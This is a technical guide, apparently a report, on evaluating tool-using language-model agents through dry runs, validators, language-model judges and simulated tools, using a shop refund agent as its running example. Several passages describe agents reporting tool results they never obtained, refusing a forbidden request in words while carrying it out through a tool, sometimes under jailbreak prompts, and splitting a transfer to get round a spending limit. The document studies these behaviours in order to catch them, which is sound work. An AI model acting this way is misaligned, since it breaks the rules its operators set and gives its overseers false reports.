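R_traj measures how well the calls match a reference, R_state measures whether the final database is correct, and P_length penalises long runs. The weights α and γ set how much each part counts. With α at 0.5 and no length penalty, a run that scores 2/3 for its calls and 0 for its final state receives about 0.33. Such partial credit is useful in training, but a release test should not let two correct calls offset a wrong payment.

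Anthropic's example for a refund agent uses separate checks. One confirms that the refund has gone through and the support ticket is resolved. Another requires calls to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation. A third limits the conversation to ten turns, and a language model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the result clearly. The tester can require a run to pass every check, or weight the checks and set a minimum total score.

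### When the reference is wrong

All these methods assume that the expected calls or end state are correct. Vaghasiya and colleagues tested this by having three experts review 496 runs from four well-known benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%). They disagreed on 9.8% of runs from the retail part of τ²-bench and 20.0% from version 4 of BFCL, which also compares simulator states.

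Some disagreements came from overly strict comparisons. In a sample of 50 longer BFCL tasks, 20 of the 25 official failures occurred because the simulator's final state differed from the expected one. Some of those agents had left out a required action, but in other cases the states differed only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request.

Other failures came from wrong answers in the test. One τ²-bench customer asked to cancel two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of any others. The agent made all five expected calls, left the database in the right state and correctly replied that the remaining flights cost $708. The agent failed because the test checked its reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights.

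Anthropic advises testers to write a reference solution for each task and confirm that it passes every check. Two experts working independently should also reach the same verdict. If many runs all fail a task, Anthropic considers a broken task more likely than an incapable agent.

### A validator for tools, parameters, state and answer

How a tester scores a run can change the conclusion. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) rescored 33,583 runs by 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Full step-by-step logs survived for 20,910 of the runs.

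The benchmark originally compared each agent's final answer with a stored reference text. But these texts, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", described the task and did not contain the answer. A text-matching rule could pass an answer that contained one of the first few longer words in the reference, so an agent could invent a temperature and pass by mentioning Mumbai.

Gurram replaced this with a validator, a program that works out the correct calls from the user's request and checks four things:

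- **Tools:** the agent made every required call, in the right order where order matters.
- **Parameters:** the arguments that the tools actually received were correct.
- **State:** for tasks that change something, the agent made exactly the expected changes.
- **Answer:** the final answer includes every required value, and each value it reports has support in the correct tool results or the request.

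A run must pass every check that applies to it. Apart from the calendar, the simulated tools always give the same output for the same input, so the validator can recompute most correct tool results. When Gurram replayed 10,396 logged calls to these tools, the simulator reproduced every result.

The two methods differed most on Gemini-2.0-Flash, which scored 63.4% by text matching and 5.6% with the validator on the same 306 runs. It executed no tool in 94% of those runs. The two methods ranked the seven models compared in almost unrelated orders, with a Kendall's τ of 0.14 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation).

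The benchmark also contained stored reference calls, which contradicted the user's request in 360 of the 945 tasks that Gurram could check (38%). The program that generated the tasks had sometimes drawn one random value for the request and another for the reference. In other cases it had ignored conditions such as "if it is in stock". The most common errors were in product numbers, the length of a weather forecast, the set of tools and the dates of appointments. When Gurram ran the validator with the stored calls instead of calls derived from the requests, average accuracy fell from 46.8% to 27.5%. A shop that generates refund tests automatically could make the same mistake, for instance by naming a mug in the customer's message and a kettle in the reference call.

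### The effect of one wrong argument

Gurram also measured how much damage a single wrong argument does. After the agent wrote its first tool call, the test program replaced one argument with a wrong value of the right type, such as Manchester instead of London or another patient's number. The agent then received the result of the altered call and carried on. Gurram compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model, giving 1,085 pairs across seven models.

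The altered argument raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and no call failed the tools' input checks, the rate rose by 44.7 points. The second figure is descriptive, because Gurram selected those pairs after seeing how the altered runs went.

The agents rarely recovered. In 157 of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong, the agent failed because it never repeated the call with the correct value. Two models showed almost no effect only because they executed so few valid calls that there was little to corrupt. A tester who looked only at the change in error rate could mistake these models for robust ones.

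Other scoring methods largely missed the effect. On the same pairs, a majority vote of three language models showed an increase of only 2.5 points, and text matching showed a decrease of 3.2 points. Text matching can miss errors because an answer about the wrong city can still share words with the reference.

### Invented tool results

Some agents reported tool results without having called a tool. In the runs with an altered first call, this happened in 0% to 42.5% of cases, depending on the model. These rates are lower bounds because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged.

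The harness caused much of the problem. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the call. Of the 469 runs by commercial models that executed no tool, 462 ended this way. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with the standard method for tool calls. Gurram suggests rejecting any final answer that follows an unexecuted call.

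A tester can catch an agent claiming an action without making the tool call for it by comparing the agent's messages with the dry-run log. If the refund agent tells the customer that it has refunded $25 but the log has no issue_refund call, the claim is false, and a tester who read only the messages would miss it.

Because all these tools were simulated, Gurram ran a pilot to test whether real ones would change the rate of invented results. Four OpenAI models each did 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. The rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. This 2.2-point difference is within the 10-point margin that Gurram had set in advance for calling the two equivalent. For GPT-4.1, however, the rate was 8.8 points lower with real tools. In most pairs of runs that differed, the difference began before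 any tool ran, when the model decided to call a tool in one run but not the other. This suggests random variation.

The pilot used different tasks from the main study and covers only invented results, so it does not show that one wrong argument would do the same damage with real tools. The other findings have limits too:

- The harness did not show the models which arguments each tool expects. When Gurram added this information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.
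- Gurram developed the validator while looking at some of the same data.
- Each pair consisted of one run with the altered argument and one without, so random variation is part of the measured effect.
- The open models' runs had no step-by-step logs and could not be part of the paired experiment.

The models are also old, and newer ones may recover from a wrong argument more often. But the errors in the stored references and the weakness of text matching do not depend on the model.

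Gurram also tested a monitor that applied simple rules while the agent was running. It stopped a run after repeated tool errors or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. The monitor stopped GPT-4o-mini on 186 tasks, 100 of which the model had answered wrongly in a separate run without the monitor. Stopping 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers.

### Language models as judges

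Some requirements are hard to write as rules, such as whether an email explains a refund clearly. For these, a tester can give the log to a second language model to judge. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) uses such a judge when no reference trajectory is available. When there is a reference, the judge can apply it more flexibly than a matching rule would. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) tells its judge to treat the reference as one solution, "not as the only valid solution". Strands Agents lets the judge call the functions that compute exact, in-order and any-order scores as tools.

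ADK splits the judgment into yes-or-no statements, asks the model about each one several times and takes the majority answer. One of its example statements is that the agent must look up a location's coordinates before requesting the weather. A rule could check this order with less computation and would give the same answer every time.

Without a fixed list of statements to check, scores can vary widely. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same model on the same 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The benchmark's judge wrote new criteria for each task in every run. Variation in the agent's behaviour also caused some of the spread.

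The wording of the judge's prompt also matters. Gurram compared the verdicts from 17 combinations of judge and prompt with those of human annotators. Agreement ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Judges have particular trouble with arguments whose source they can't see. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 257 requests in which the correct value was one of eight entries in an earlier tool result. The judges saw only the first 1,000 characters of that result. The correct entry was within those characters in one version and after them in the other. A wrong entry was visible in both versions.

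The researchers measured how often a judge scored a correct value higher than a wrong one, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. The four judges did so between 92% and nearly 100% of the time when the correct entry was visible, but only 40% to 49% of the time when it was hidden. Similarly, if a long order record is cut off after the kettle but before the mug, a judge might approve a $60 refund because $60 is the only price it can see.

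Showing the full history solved this problem for the three judges that received it, but a related problem remained. In a wider test, all seven judges accepted correct values less often when they were defaults from the tool's description than when they came from the conversation. The gap ranged from 14 to 51 percentage points, even though the judges could see the description. Ma and colleagues got better results by having a separate model read the full history and write down the expected value before the judge saw the agent's call. On the test with hidden entries, this raised all four judges above 98%. The separate model must not see the agent's value, because judges also tended to accept wrong values when the researchers showed them passages containing those values. The agent's reasoning may also sway a judge that reads it.

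Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend using rules first and a language model only for what remains. In their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, the model judges things like the quality of a message and cannot overturn a failed rule. Its verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 runs (95.5%). In the other 19, it failed a run that the experts would have passed, which is the safer kind of mistake for a payment agent. The tasks in Tool-Veritas differ from those in the four benchmarks they audited, so the agreement rates are not directly comparable.

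### Human reviewers

Anthropic calls human review the gold standard and uses it to calibrate language-model judges, but says it is slow and expensive. The experts in Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit spent 89 hours on 496 runs, or about 10.8 minutes per run. At that rate, reviewing the shop's 500 logs would take about 90 hours.

People also make mistakes when they lack the right information. In Gurram's study, three annotators judged 100 runs and were unanimous on 91. The validator could check 85 and disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18. A comparison with the correct tool results supported the validator in 16 of these cases and the annotators in none. The other two were unclear.

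In eight of the 18 cases, the agent called no tool but described a plausible result. In another four, it rightly refused an action, such as booking an occupied time slot, and the annotators marked it wrong because the reference was written as if the action had happened. The annotators worked from the same vague reference texts as the language-model judges, so their high agreement showed only that they were applying the same flawed standard.

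This is not a fair test of how well people can review a log, because the sample was small and a single person settled the disputes. The experts in the audit saw the full record, but their verdicts were the standard for judging the benchmarks, so nobody measured how often they missed an error. A reviewer of the refund agent should at least have the customer's message, the tool results and the $50 rule next to the log. Without these, an $85 refund for order 1042 can look normal, since the customer paid $85.

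## How closely do simulated responses match real tools?

A reviewer can judge an agent fairly only if the tool responses it received resemble those it would get in production. For a tool such as issue_refund, a faithful simulator has to do four things:

- It accepts the calls that the real tool would accept and rejects the rest. A $25 refund for the mug goes through, but a refund for a teapot that is not in the order does not.
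- Its replies have the same form as real ones, with plausible content. If the payment provider returns a refund number and the status "pending", the simulator does too.
- It remembers earlier writes, so the next get_order call shows the mug as refunded.
- It fails as the real tool fails, for example with the provider's own error code for an expired card.

### ToolEmu

In *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) described ToolEmu, an early attempt to simulate tools with a language model. The tester wrote a description of each tool, and GPT-4 used it to make up replies to the agent's calls, so nobody had to build the tool. The aim was to find dangerous behaviour, so one version of the simulator invented circumstances in which a careless agent would do harm. A second language model then read the whole run and graded how risky the agent's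 actions were.

Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu flagged to be realistic. In its 144 test cases, which covered 36 groups of tools, even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. A grading model produced that rate, so it probably includes some failures that would not have happened with real tools. The cases were also high-stakes, so the rate is a poor guide to how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary work.

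Newer simulators draw on more than a tool's description. *ParaAgent* (2026) trains its simulator on 241,949 real requests and their responses. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses more than 10 million recorded interactions with real environments, including command lines, websites and phone apps. Other projects give the simulating model the tool's code, or have it write a program that replaces the tool.

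Researchers built most of these systems to train agents. A few wrong replies among thousands of training runs may do little harm, but one wrong reply in a release test can let a faulty agent pass.

### Accepting and rejecting the right calls

*MCP-Persona* compared simulated tools with the real ones in Lark, a workplace app for messages and calendars. The researchers took 50 recorded interactions with Lark and had simulators of its 14 tools answer the same calls. Half of the calls had succeeded in Lark and half had failed. Before each comparison, the researchers gave the simulator the data Lark had held at the time of the call, so that it wouldn't reject the call just because a user's record was missing.

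A simulator built from Lark's documentation alone rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls and accepted 8 of the 25 invalid ones. It was right 58% of the time, not much better than chance. The researchers' own simulator, a set of Python programs, rejected 2 valid calls and accepted 1 invalid one, so it was right 94% of the time.

The second simulator did better because it was based on recordings of the real tools. People wrote valid calls for each tool and ran them on test accounts. A language model then made these calls invalid, for instance by leaving out a required field or combining contradictory arguments. The researchers also ran the altered calls, and a language model wrote the simulator's code from all the recorded responses. The code captured rules that the documentation didn't mention. The test covers only one product, though, and a tester rarely knows the exact starting data.

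Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *SynthTools*, got high accuracy from a language model without any such recordings. As in Gecko, fixed rules check the form of each call and a language model does the rest, using a short description of the current data. The researchers tested 698 responses to four kinds of call:

- malformed calls, such as one with a missing argument
- well-formed calls that break one of the tool's rules or contradict the data
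- valid calls about something the data does not mention, where the simulator has to invent a reply
- valid calls whose correct reply is already in the data.

A manual check of 200 responses to the first three kinds found 94% correct. A program checked the other 498, all of the fourth kind, and found 98% correct. The fourth kind is the easiest, since the model only has to find the answer and return it. A language model had also invented all the tools in this test, so there were no real tools to compare against, and a response counted as correct if it fitted the tool's description.

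A second experiment used 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools run as code. The simulator's response matched the code's in 151 of 161 calls (94%). Most mismatches occurred because the simulator and the code made their checks in different orders. For example, if a refund call has both an expired login and a wrong item name, the real tool might report the login error first and the simulator the item error, so the agent would start by fixing a different problem.

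These figures don't establish that a description is enough, because a benchmark's tools probably have fewer undocumented rules than a commercial product like Lark. Castellani and colleagues could also discard tools that were hard to simulate, and their filter cut the collection from 85,447 tools to 73,883. A shop whose agent uses issue_refund can't leave that tool out, even if a model simulates it badly.

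### Remembering what has changed

A simulator can give the right reply to a write and still store the wrong data. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured the two separately. They took 400 tool calls from 167 small programs, such as a system for managing investment funds. For each call, a language model received the current data and the tool's code, and had to predict both the reply and every change to the data. The researchers ran the code and compared the results. For the refund agent, one such test might look like this:

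```
data before:  order 1042: mug not refunded; payment ledger: empty
call:         issue_refund(1042, mug, 25)

reply:        "Refund of $25 issued"
changes:      order 1042: mug refunded
              payment ledger: new entry, $25
```

The test covered seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a call changed nothing, the models predicted the data correctly 99–100% of the time. When a call changed data, they predicted every change correctly only 10–23% of the time. Five of the models still gave exactly the right reply to 64–82% of these calls. The other two scored much lower on replies, partly because they left out the structure around the message, an omission that would be easy to fix.

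Calls that make more changes are usually harder to simulate. In a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes, the models predicted the data correctly for 53–81% of calls with one change, 22–39% of those with two and 1–6% of those with five. However, most models did well on a call that blocks ten consecutive dates in a calendar, which makes ten changes that all follow the same pattern.

Even when the models reasoned before answering, they still scored only 19–25% on calls that changed data. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model for this job. It beat the best of the seven on the 400 calls overall (45.3% against 42.3%), but was right on only 2% of those with five changes.

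These scores are partly too harsh because predictions must match exactly. For example, one call that checks a login code changes five values, including the time of the check. A model listed all five but got the time wrong by 34 seconds, so the whole prediction counted as a failure, even though that error would matter to few agents. However, values of this kind appeared in only 23–28% of the failures with three or more changes, so they can't explain most of those failures. Omitting new records was a more serious mistake. When a failed prediction should have included a new record, the models left it out 68–79% of the time. In the refund case, the missing record could be the ledger entry.

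In other ways, the test made the task easier for the models. They saw the tool's code and started each call with correct data, so a mistake in one call could not affect the next. A developer who has the tool's code and data could often run a copy of the tool instead of simulating it.

A simulator can give a correct reply while getting the underlying data wrong, and this is hard to notice. For GLM-5, the model with the best replies, between 58% and 90% of the wrong data predictions came with a fully correct reply, depending on the number of changes. The agent sees no sign of the error until it reads the data again, and a reviewer who looks only at the log may never notice it. If a tester grades the agent on the simulated end state, the grade will reflect the simulator's mistake.

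### Errors that flatter the agent and errors that count against it

Some simulators invent records because their prompts call for it. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) includes a prompt instructing the simulating model to look for matching data in an example conversation and to "generate reasonable results" if there is none. Models also invent records without such instructions. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the agent requested an analysis of Toyota's shares, and DeepSeek-V3.2 added a full analysis of Sony's.

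A simulator can also contradict data in its own prompt. Another call was meant to mark a task as completed. The data listed the task as in progress, but DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that it was already complete. Two other models rejected the same call, one because of an unfinished earlier task and the other because the task supposedly did not exist.

A simulator is too lenient if it accepts calls that the real tool would reject. Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier simulator, StableToolBench, for generating a response to every call, valid or not. Simulators can also invent rules and reject valid calls. One call in *EnvSimBench* added three valid wildlife sightings, but four of the six models that the paper describes rejected them. Three treated latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid. The fourth treated the sightings as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than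 11 days apart.

Finally, a simulator may return a generic error where the real tool would return one that identifies the problem. The documentation-only simulator in *MCP-Persona* returned generic errors instead of Lark's specific error codes. *ParaAgent*'s simulator can produce rate-limit errors and network failures, but a refund can also fail for payment-specific reasons, which the tester has to add separately.

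Leniency and invented records mostly make an agent look better than it is. Lost data, invented rules and generic errors mostly make it look worse. Each of them can also work the other way, as the refund agent shows:

| Simulator error | Agent looks better | Agent looks worse |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | A refund to an expired card succeeds, so the agent never has to handle the failure. | A misspelled item name goes through, so the agent gets no chance to correct it. |
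| Invented records | The agent mistypes the order number and receives a plausible order. | An invented note says the shop has already replaced the mug, so the agent refuses the refund. |
| Lost data | The agent also refunds the kettle, but the stored data doesn't show it and the end-state check passes. | The agent checks its work, sees no refund and issues a second one. |
| Invented rules | The simulator blocks a duplicate refund that the real tool would have paid. | The simulator rejects a valid refund and the agent gives up. |
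| Generic errors | A short "refund failed" replaces a long response that the agent would have misread. | The message does not mention the expired card, so the agent keeps retrying. |

Leniency in a simulator is a particular concern because, as Gurram found, agents rarely recover once a tool has accepted a wrong argument. Simulator errors that help an agent pass are also less likely to be caught, because people usually investigate failed runs but rarely investigate passed ones. Testers should therefore check the simulator's replies in some of the passed runs too.

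### Language-model simulators compared with coded ones

The main advantage of simulating tools with a language model is that it can cover many fields and tools. Castellani and colleagues' collection spans 100 fields, from healthcare to financial trading. By their count, ACEBench and τ²-bench, which both use coded tools, cover only eight and five broad domains. Zhang and colleagues simulated 8,578 tools from their specifications.

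A model that can respond to any tool call won't necessarily respond correctly. Zhang and colleagues warn that their simulator, Gecko, is less suitable for tools that depend on hidden databases or fast-changing systems. When they used it on τ²-bench, where the agent cannot see the existing bookings in advance, they ran lookups on the benchmark's own database and simulated only the writes.

A coded simulator costs more to build than a language-model simulator but less to run. The one in *MCP-Persona* needed test accounts, handwritten calls and people to check how its data was organised, but the finished programs could answer calls without a language model. A language-model simulator needs little preparation but uses the model for every reply. On simple tasks with GPT-4o, giving the agent up to three rounds of correction in Gecko raised the average cost per task from about 1 cent to 2.6 cents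 and the average time from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds. At that rate, the shop's 500 refund runs would cost about $8 more, much less than a few hours of a programmer's time.

Coded simulators are more repeatable than language-model simulators, because the same call on the same data normally gets the same reply. Developers can make a language-model simulator more repeatable by reusing its replies, as Li, Cai and colleagues do in *PhGPO* (2026), but this doesn't make the replies more accurate. If the first reply gives the wrong price for a mug, every later run gets the same wrong price. When the simulating model is unavailable, their system can return a stock reply instead. A tester who copies this design should mark the runs that received stock replies, because otherwise an outage could look like a fault in the agent.

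The difference matters most in long runs, where a language model's mistakes can build up. The best model in Liu and colleagues' larger test handled 81% of single-change calls correctly. If it had the same chance of success on each of five such calls in a row, and the mistakes were independent, the data would be correct at the end in only about 35% of runs:

0.81 × 0.81 × 0.81 × 0.81 × 0.81 ≈ 0.35

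This is only an illustration, since real mistakes are unlikely to be independent and some would not affect the agent. Zhang and colleagues limit the build-up of mistakes by running the real tools at the end of each conversation turn, but a dry run can't do this for calls that write data.

A simulator written in code can store data without losing any, but its mistakes are systematic. If the programmer forgets that the payment provider rejects refunds after 90 days, the simulator will accept a late refund every time, and repeating the test won't reveal the problem. However, the programmer only has to correct the mistake once.

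Many simulators, including Gecko and the one in *SynthTools*, combine the two methods. Gecko also uses separate prompts to write replies, update the data and judge the result, which seems to help. On one set of longer tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time without Gecko, 72% after rehearsing in it, and 58% after rehearsing in a version that did all of this in a single prompt.

For the refund agent, it makes sense to simulate get_order and issue_refund with code, because they share data and involve money. A language model would be a better choice for simulating a tool that searches the shop's help pages, because the replies are mostly text and don't depend on earlier calls.

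### Realistic replies and the same next action

A reply can look real and still lead the agent to do something different. Suppose the shop does not refund mugs from a clearance sale, and the mug in order 1042 came from one. Here are the real reply to get_order and two simulated ones:

```
real:         {"item": "mug", "price": 25.00, "refundable": false}
simulated A:  {"item": "mug", "price": 25.00, "refundable": true}
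simulated B:  mug, $25, no refunds on this item
```

Reply A differs from the real one by a single word, but it would lead the agent to pay $25 that the shop does not owe. Reply B looks nothing like the real one, but the agent would probably still correctly refuse the refund. A score based on shared wording would favour A. *MCP-Persona* reports several such scores alongside its counts of accepted and rejected calls, but the counts are more useful for a dry run. *Seer* (2026), which compares simulated search results with real ones, explicitly does not treat similar text as a sign of factual accuracy.

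*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) argues that a simulator does not need to reproduce the real world perfectly. When an agent is learning to use a weather tool, the paper says, choosing the right tool, entering the right city and date, and reading the answer correctly matter more than whether the reported temperature is true.

That is a good argument for training, and it partly holds for a dry run. If the simulator prices the mug at $27 and the agent refunds $27, the tester still learns that the agent copies the price correctly. The argument fails when the agent's next step should depend on a detail, such as whether the item is refundable or whether the shop has already paid. The tester should identify these details and take them from real records.

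Zhang and colleagues came close to testing whether simulating tools changes a test's conclusion. They had a language model judge GPT-4o's solutions to a set of multi-step tasks twice, once with responses from the benchmark's working tools and once with simulated responses, and compared its verdicts with the official ones. The judge recognised 96.7% of the correct solutions with the working tools and 91.3% with the simulated ones. It recognised 87.5% of the failed solutions in both cases.

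However, the agent's calls were the same in both versions, so the experiment could not show whether a simulated reply would have led the agent to make a different call. The other evaluations in this section do not measure that either. Gurram's pilot ran agents with both real and simulated tools, but compared only how often the agents invented results. OpenAI has tested whether simulated runs can be told apart from real ones.

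A developer can measure how simulated replies affect the agent's next action. Reading an order has no side effects, so the developer can call the real get_order tool for 50 past orders and have the simulator answer the same 50 calls. The agent then continues 20 times from each reply, and a program records its next call without executing it. Because agents vary between runs, the developer also needs a second set of 20 continuations from each real reply to see how much the results differ by chance. Suppose that for order 1042, the agent tries to refund $25 in 19 of the first 20 continuations from the real reply and 18 of the second 20, but in only 12 of the 20 from the simulated reply. The simulated reply is probably changing the agent's decision, and the developer can compare the two replies to find the detail responsible.

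## Which faults does a dry run find, and which appear only when the tools run?

A dry run can find faults in the agent's decisions, but it finds few of the faults that arise once a call reaches the real tool. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) gives three possible causes of a failed tool call: the agent supplied a wrong argument, the external service was unavailable, or the tool returned a malformed response that the agent did not check. A reviewer can see a wrong argument in the log of any dry run. The other two appear only if the tools run or the tester simulates them.

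### Faults visible in the log

A reviewer can find five kinds of fault by comparing the log with what they know about the case:

| Fault | Example with order 1042 | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The customer asks whether the shop has already paid, and the agent calls issue_refund instead of get_order. | The customer's message |
| Wrong argument | The agent refunds the kettle instead of the mug. | The message and the order |
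| Wrong order | The agent announces the refund before issuing it. | The rules on order |
| Missing approval | The agent refunds $85 without asking anyone. | The $50 rule and any approvals |
| Forbidden call | The agent refunds the mug twice. | The list of forbidden calls |

The harness also has to log the agent's requests for approval. Otherwise, an $85 refund that a colleague approved looks the same as one that nobody approved.

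A program can find some faulty calls without information about the task. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested this on shell commands, which tell an operating system which program to run and with which options. The test set held 9,930 commands for 482 programs. A fifth were valid commands from a human-written collection. Althoubi made the rest by breaking commands in four ways: naming a program that does not exist, garbling the syntax, adding an invalid long option, or adding an invalid short option.

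The verifier checks a command without running it. It uses the shell's own parser to check the syntax, confirms that the program exists on the machine, and looks up each option in the program's help text. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, typically in under 3 milliseconds. All 198 false alarms came from the option check, which had missed real options in the help text. When Althoubi made the verifier ignore one ambiguous type of option, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many errors, although none of the errors in the test used that type.

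Four out of five commands in this test were invalid, a far higher share than a capable agent would write. If 50 of an agent's 1,000 commands were invalid, the verifier would catch about 48 of them but also flag about 95 valid ones, so two out of three alarms would be false. Althoubi suggests blocking commands that fail the syntax or program check, but only giving a warning when an option is doubtful.

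The verifier does not check whether a command does what the user intended, so it would pass a valid command that deletes the wrong folder. Finding that kind of mistake requires a reviewer who knows what the user asked for, or a rule based on that request.

### Why the calls tell more than the words

An agent can refuse a request in its message and still carry it out through a tool. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often this happens in six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, using mock tools from six regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. Most of the 17,420 runs contained a request for something forbidden, such as exporting patient records. Many of these requests used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. Depending on the run, the developer's standing instructions were neutral, stressed safety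 or encouraged tool use. A program checked each run for forbidden calls and, separately, for a refusal in the final message.

With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of the runs with forbidden requests, while the other five models did so in 21–33%. Much of Claude's lead came from runs in which it called no tools. Among runs with at least one tool call, the models avoided forbidden calls in 11–24%.

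Even with instructions that stressed safety, the models refused in words but still made a forbidden call in 219 of about 4,500 runs (5%). With instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused in words (79%). A tester who read only the final messages would have counted all of these runs as safe.

Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound. The tools returned sensitive data whatever the agent asked for, and refusals were counted only in the final message, so a model could have fetched the data, seen what it was and declined to pass it on. That still breaks a rule against access, but it is better than disclosing the records. A refusal in the final message can't undo a payment, though, as when the refund agent issues $85 and then writes that a colleague must approve it first.

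Cartagena and Teixeira also compared runs with and without software that blocked forbidden calls. They detected no difference in how often the models attempted such calls, although they could have missed a difference of less than about 10 percentage points. This is mildly encouraging for dry runs, which also hold calls back. However, a model makes its first forbidden call before it can learn of the block, and the experiment used only mock tools.

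Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, compared the written responses of two older models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, with their actions. In a simulated bank, the rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum into several transfers. In 1,500 runs, the models handled the same requests without tools, with tools in a bank that let violations through, and with tools in a bank that blocked them.

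Without tools, Llama never gave an answer that broke the rules. Mistral did so in 2–18% of runs for three of the five types of request. With tools, Llama broke the rules or tried to in 63% of runs with plain requests, and in 85% when the request presented the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral's rates were 0% and 76%. In one example, a model without tools refused to move $2,000 because of the limit, but when given a tool, it made two transfers of $1,000. In the bank that blocked violations, it tried to send the full amount at once.

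The refund agent could get around its limit in the same way, by splitting an $85 refund into $45 and $40. A rule that checks each call separately would allow both refunds, so the reviewer or the program has to add up the refunds for each order.

Yu and colleagues also report that for requests involving arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs but completed one in only 41%. They conclude that counting only completed violations underestimates the risk. That is a good reason to count attempts, as a dry-run log does, but the size of the gap may be an artefact of the test setup. Both percentages appear to cover 100 runs, 50 with each of two banks. A forbidden transfer could go through at only one of them, which alone would halve the completion rate.

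### Faults that need a running tool

Other faults depend on the live system or on other people, so the log of a dry run with smooth, invented responses will not show them:

| Fault | Cause | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing permission | The live agent has fewer rights than its task requires. | The payment provider refuses every refund. |
| Rate limit | Live traffic exceeds the number of calls a service accepts. | Refunds fail in the week after Christmas. |
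| Partial write | A program or connection fails partway through an action. | The money leaves, but no confirmation arrives. |
| Concurrent users | Someone else changes the same data during the run. | A colleague refunds the mug by phone. |
| Hostile text | An outsider puts instructions into data that the agent reads. | A note on the order says to refund everything. |
| Effects further down the line | The change sets off other software. | The refund closes the order and cancels delivery of the kettle. |

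Permissions are easy to overlook because tests often bypass them. *My agents weren't allowed to use the tool I was testing* (Saxton, 2026) describes a two-week trial of a new search tool in a home system of several agents. The agents had instructions to prefer the new tool and fall back on the old one. Saxton called the new tool directly and got a correct answer, but direct calls skip the permission check. On the first day, Saxton started one job the way the scheduler would, and the system refused the agent access because the new tool was not on any list of permitted tools.

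Without that run, the agents would have used the old tool for two weeks and produced normal-looking results. The final comparison would have been between the old tool and itself. Saxton now has the agent make the check, started the same way and with the same permissions as in real use.

A dry run can miss the same fault if its wrapper answers a call before the permission check. A successful live call to get_order is only weak evidence that refunds will work, because an account that can read orders may lack permission to issue refunds. The developer also has to check the payment provider's settings or refund a test order.

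*ReliabilityBench* (2026) lists likely sources of other live faults. Slow spells in a service cause timeouts, inconsistent caches return stale data, and version mismatches change the response format. A dry run that handles one case at a time puts little load on a service, so it is unlikely to reach a rate limit. A mock response also keeps its old format after the provider introduces a new one.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* deliberately adds faults to its tests. Each fault has a 30% chance of being a timeout, 25% a server error and 20% a rate limit, with four rarer faults making up the rest. These percentages were chosen rather than measured, so a team would do better to use its own provider's error records.

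#### The same calls with different results

When a write only partly completes, the same tool call can have different results depending on the software around the agent. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, recorded 96 responses from two models and replayed the same tool calls through several versions of an agent's software while injecting crashes and other faults. The target system kept a separate record of what happened.

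In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, each of three simpler versions carried out the action more than once in 117, while the full version never did. The full version labels each action so that the target can detect a repeat, and it keeps its own record of unfinished actions. When Xu switched off the step that queries the target about these unfinished actions, there were still no duplicates, but after all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, the software could not determine whether the action had happened. The full version also had about a seventh of the simplest version's throughput. The calls were identical in every version, so a reviewer could not have used them to predict which versions would repeat the action.

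An agent that gets no confirmation of a payment may repeat the call and pay the customer twice. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* describes two other mistakes. The agent may assume that the payment worked and leave the customer unpaid, or it may try to reverse a payment that never happened.

The paper also describes faults that occur only when two parties act on the same thing. In one example, two coding agents start from the same version of a file and publish incompatible updates. Each agent's log looks fine on its own. At the shop, the agent and a colleague could both look up order 1042, see that nobody has refunded the mug, and refund it. In a simulated dry run, the agent is usually the only one working on the order.

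#### Hostile text and hidden workflows

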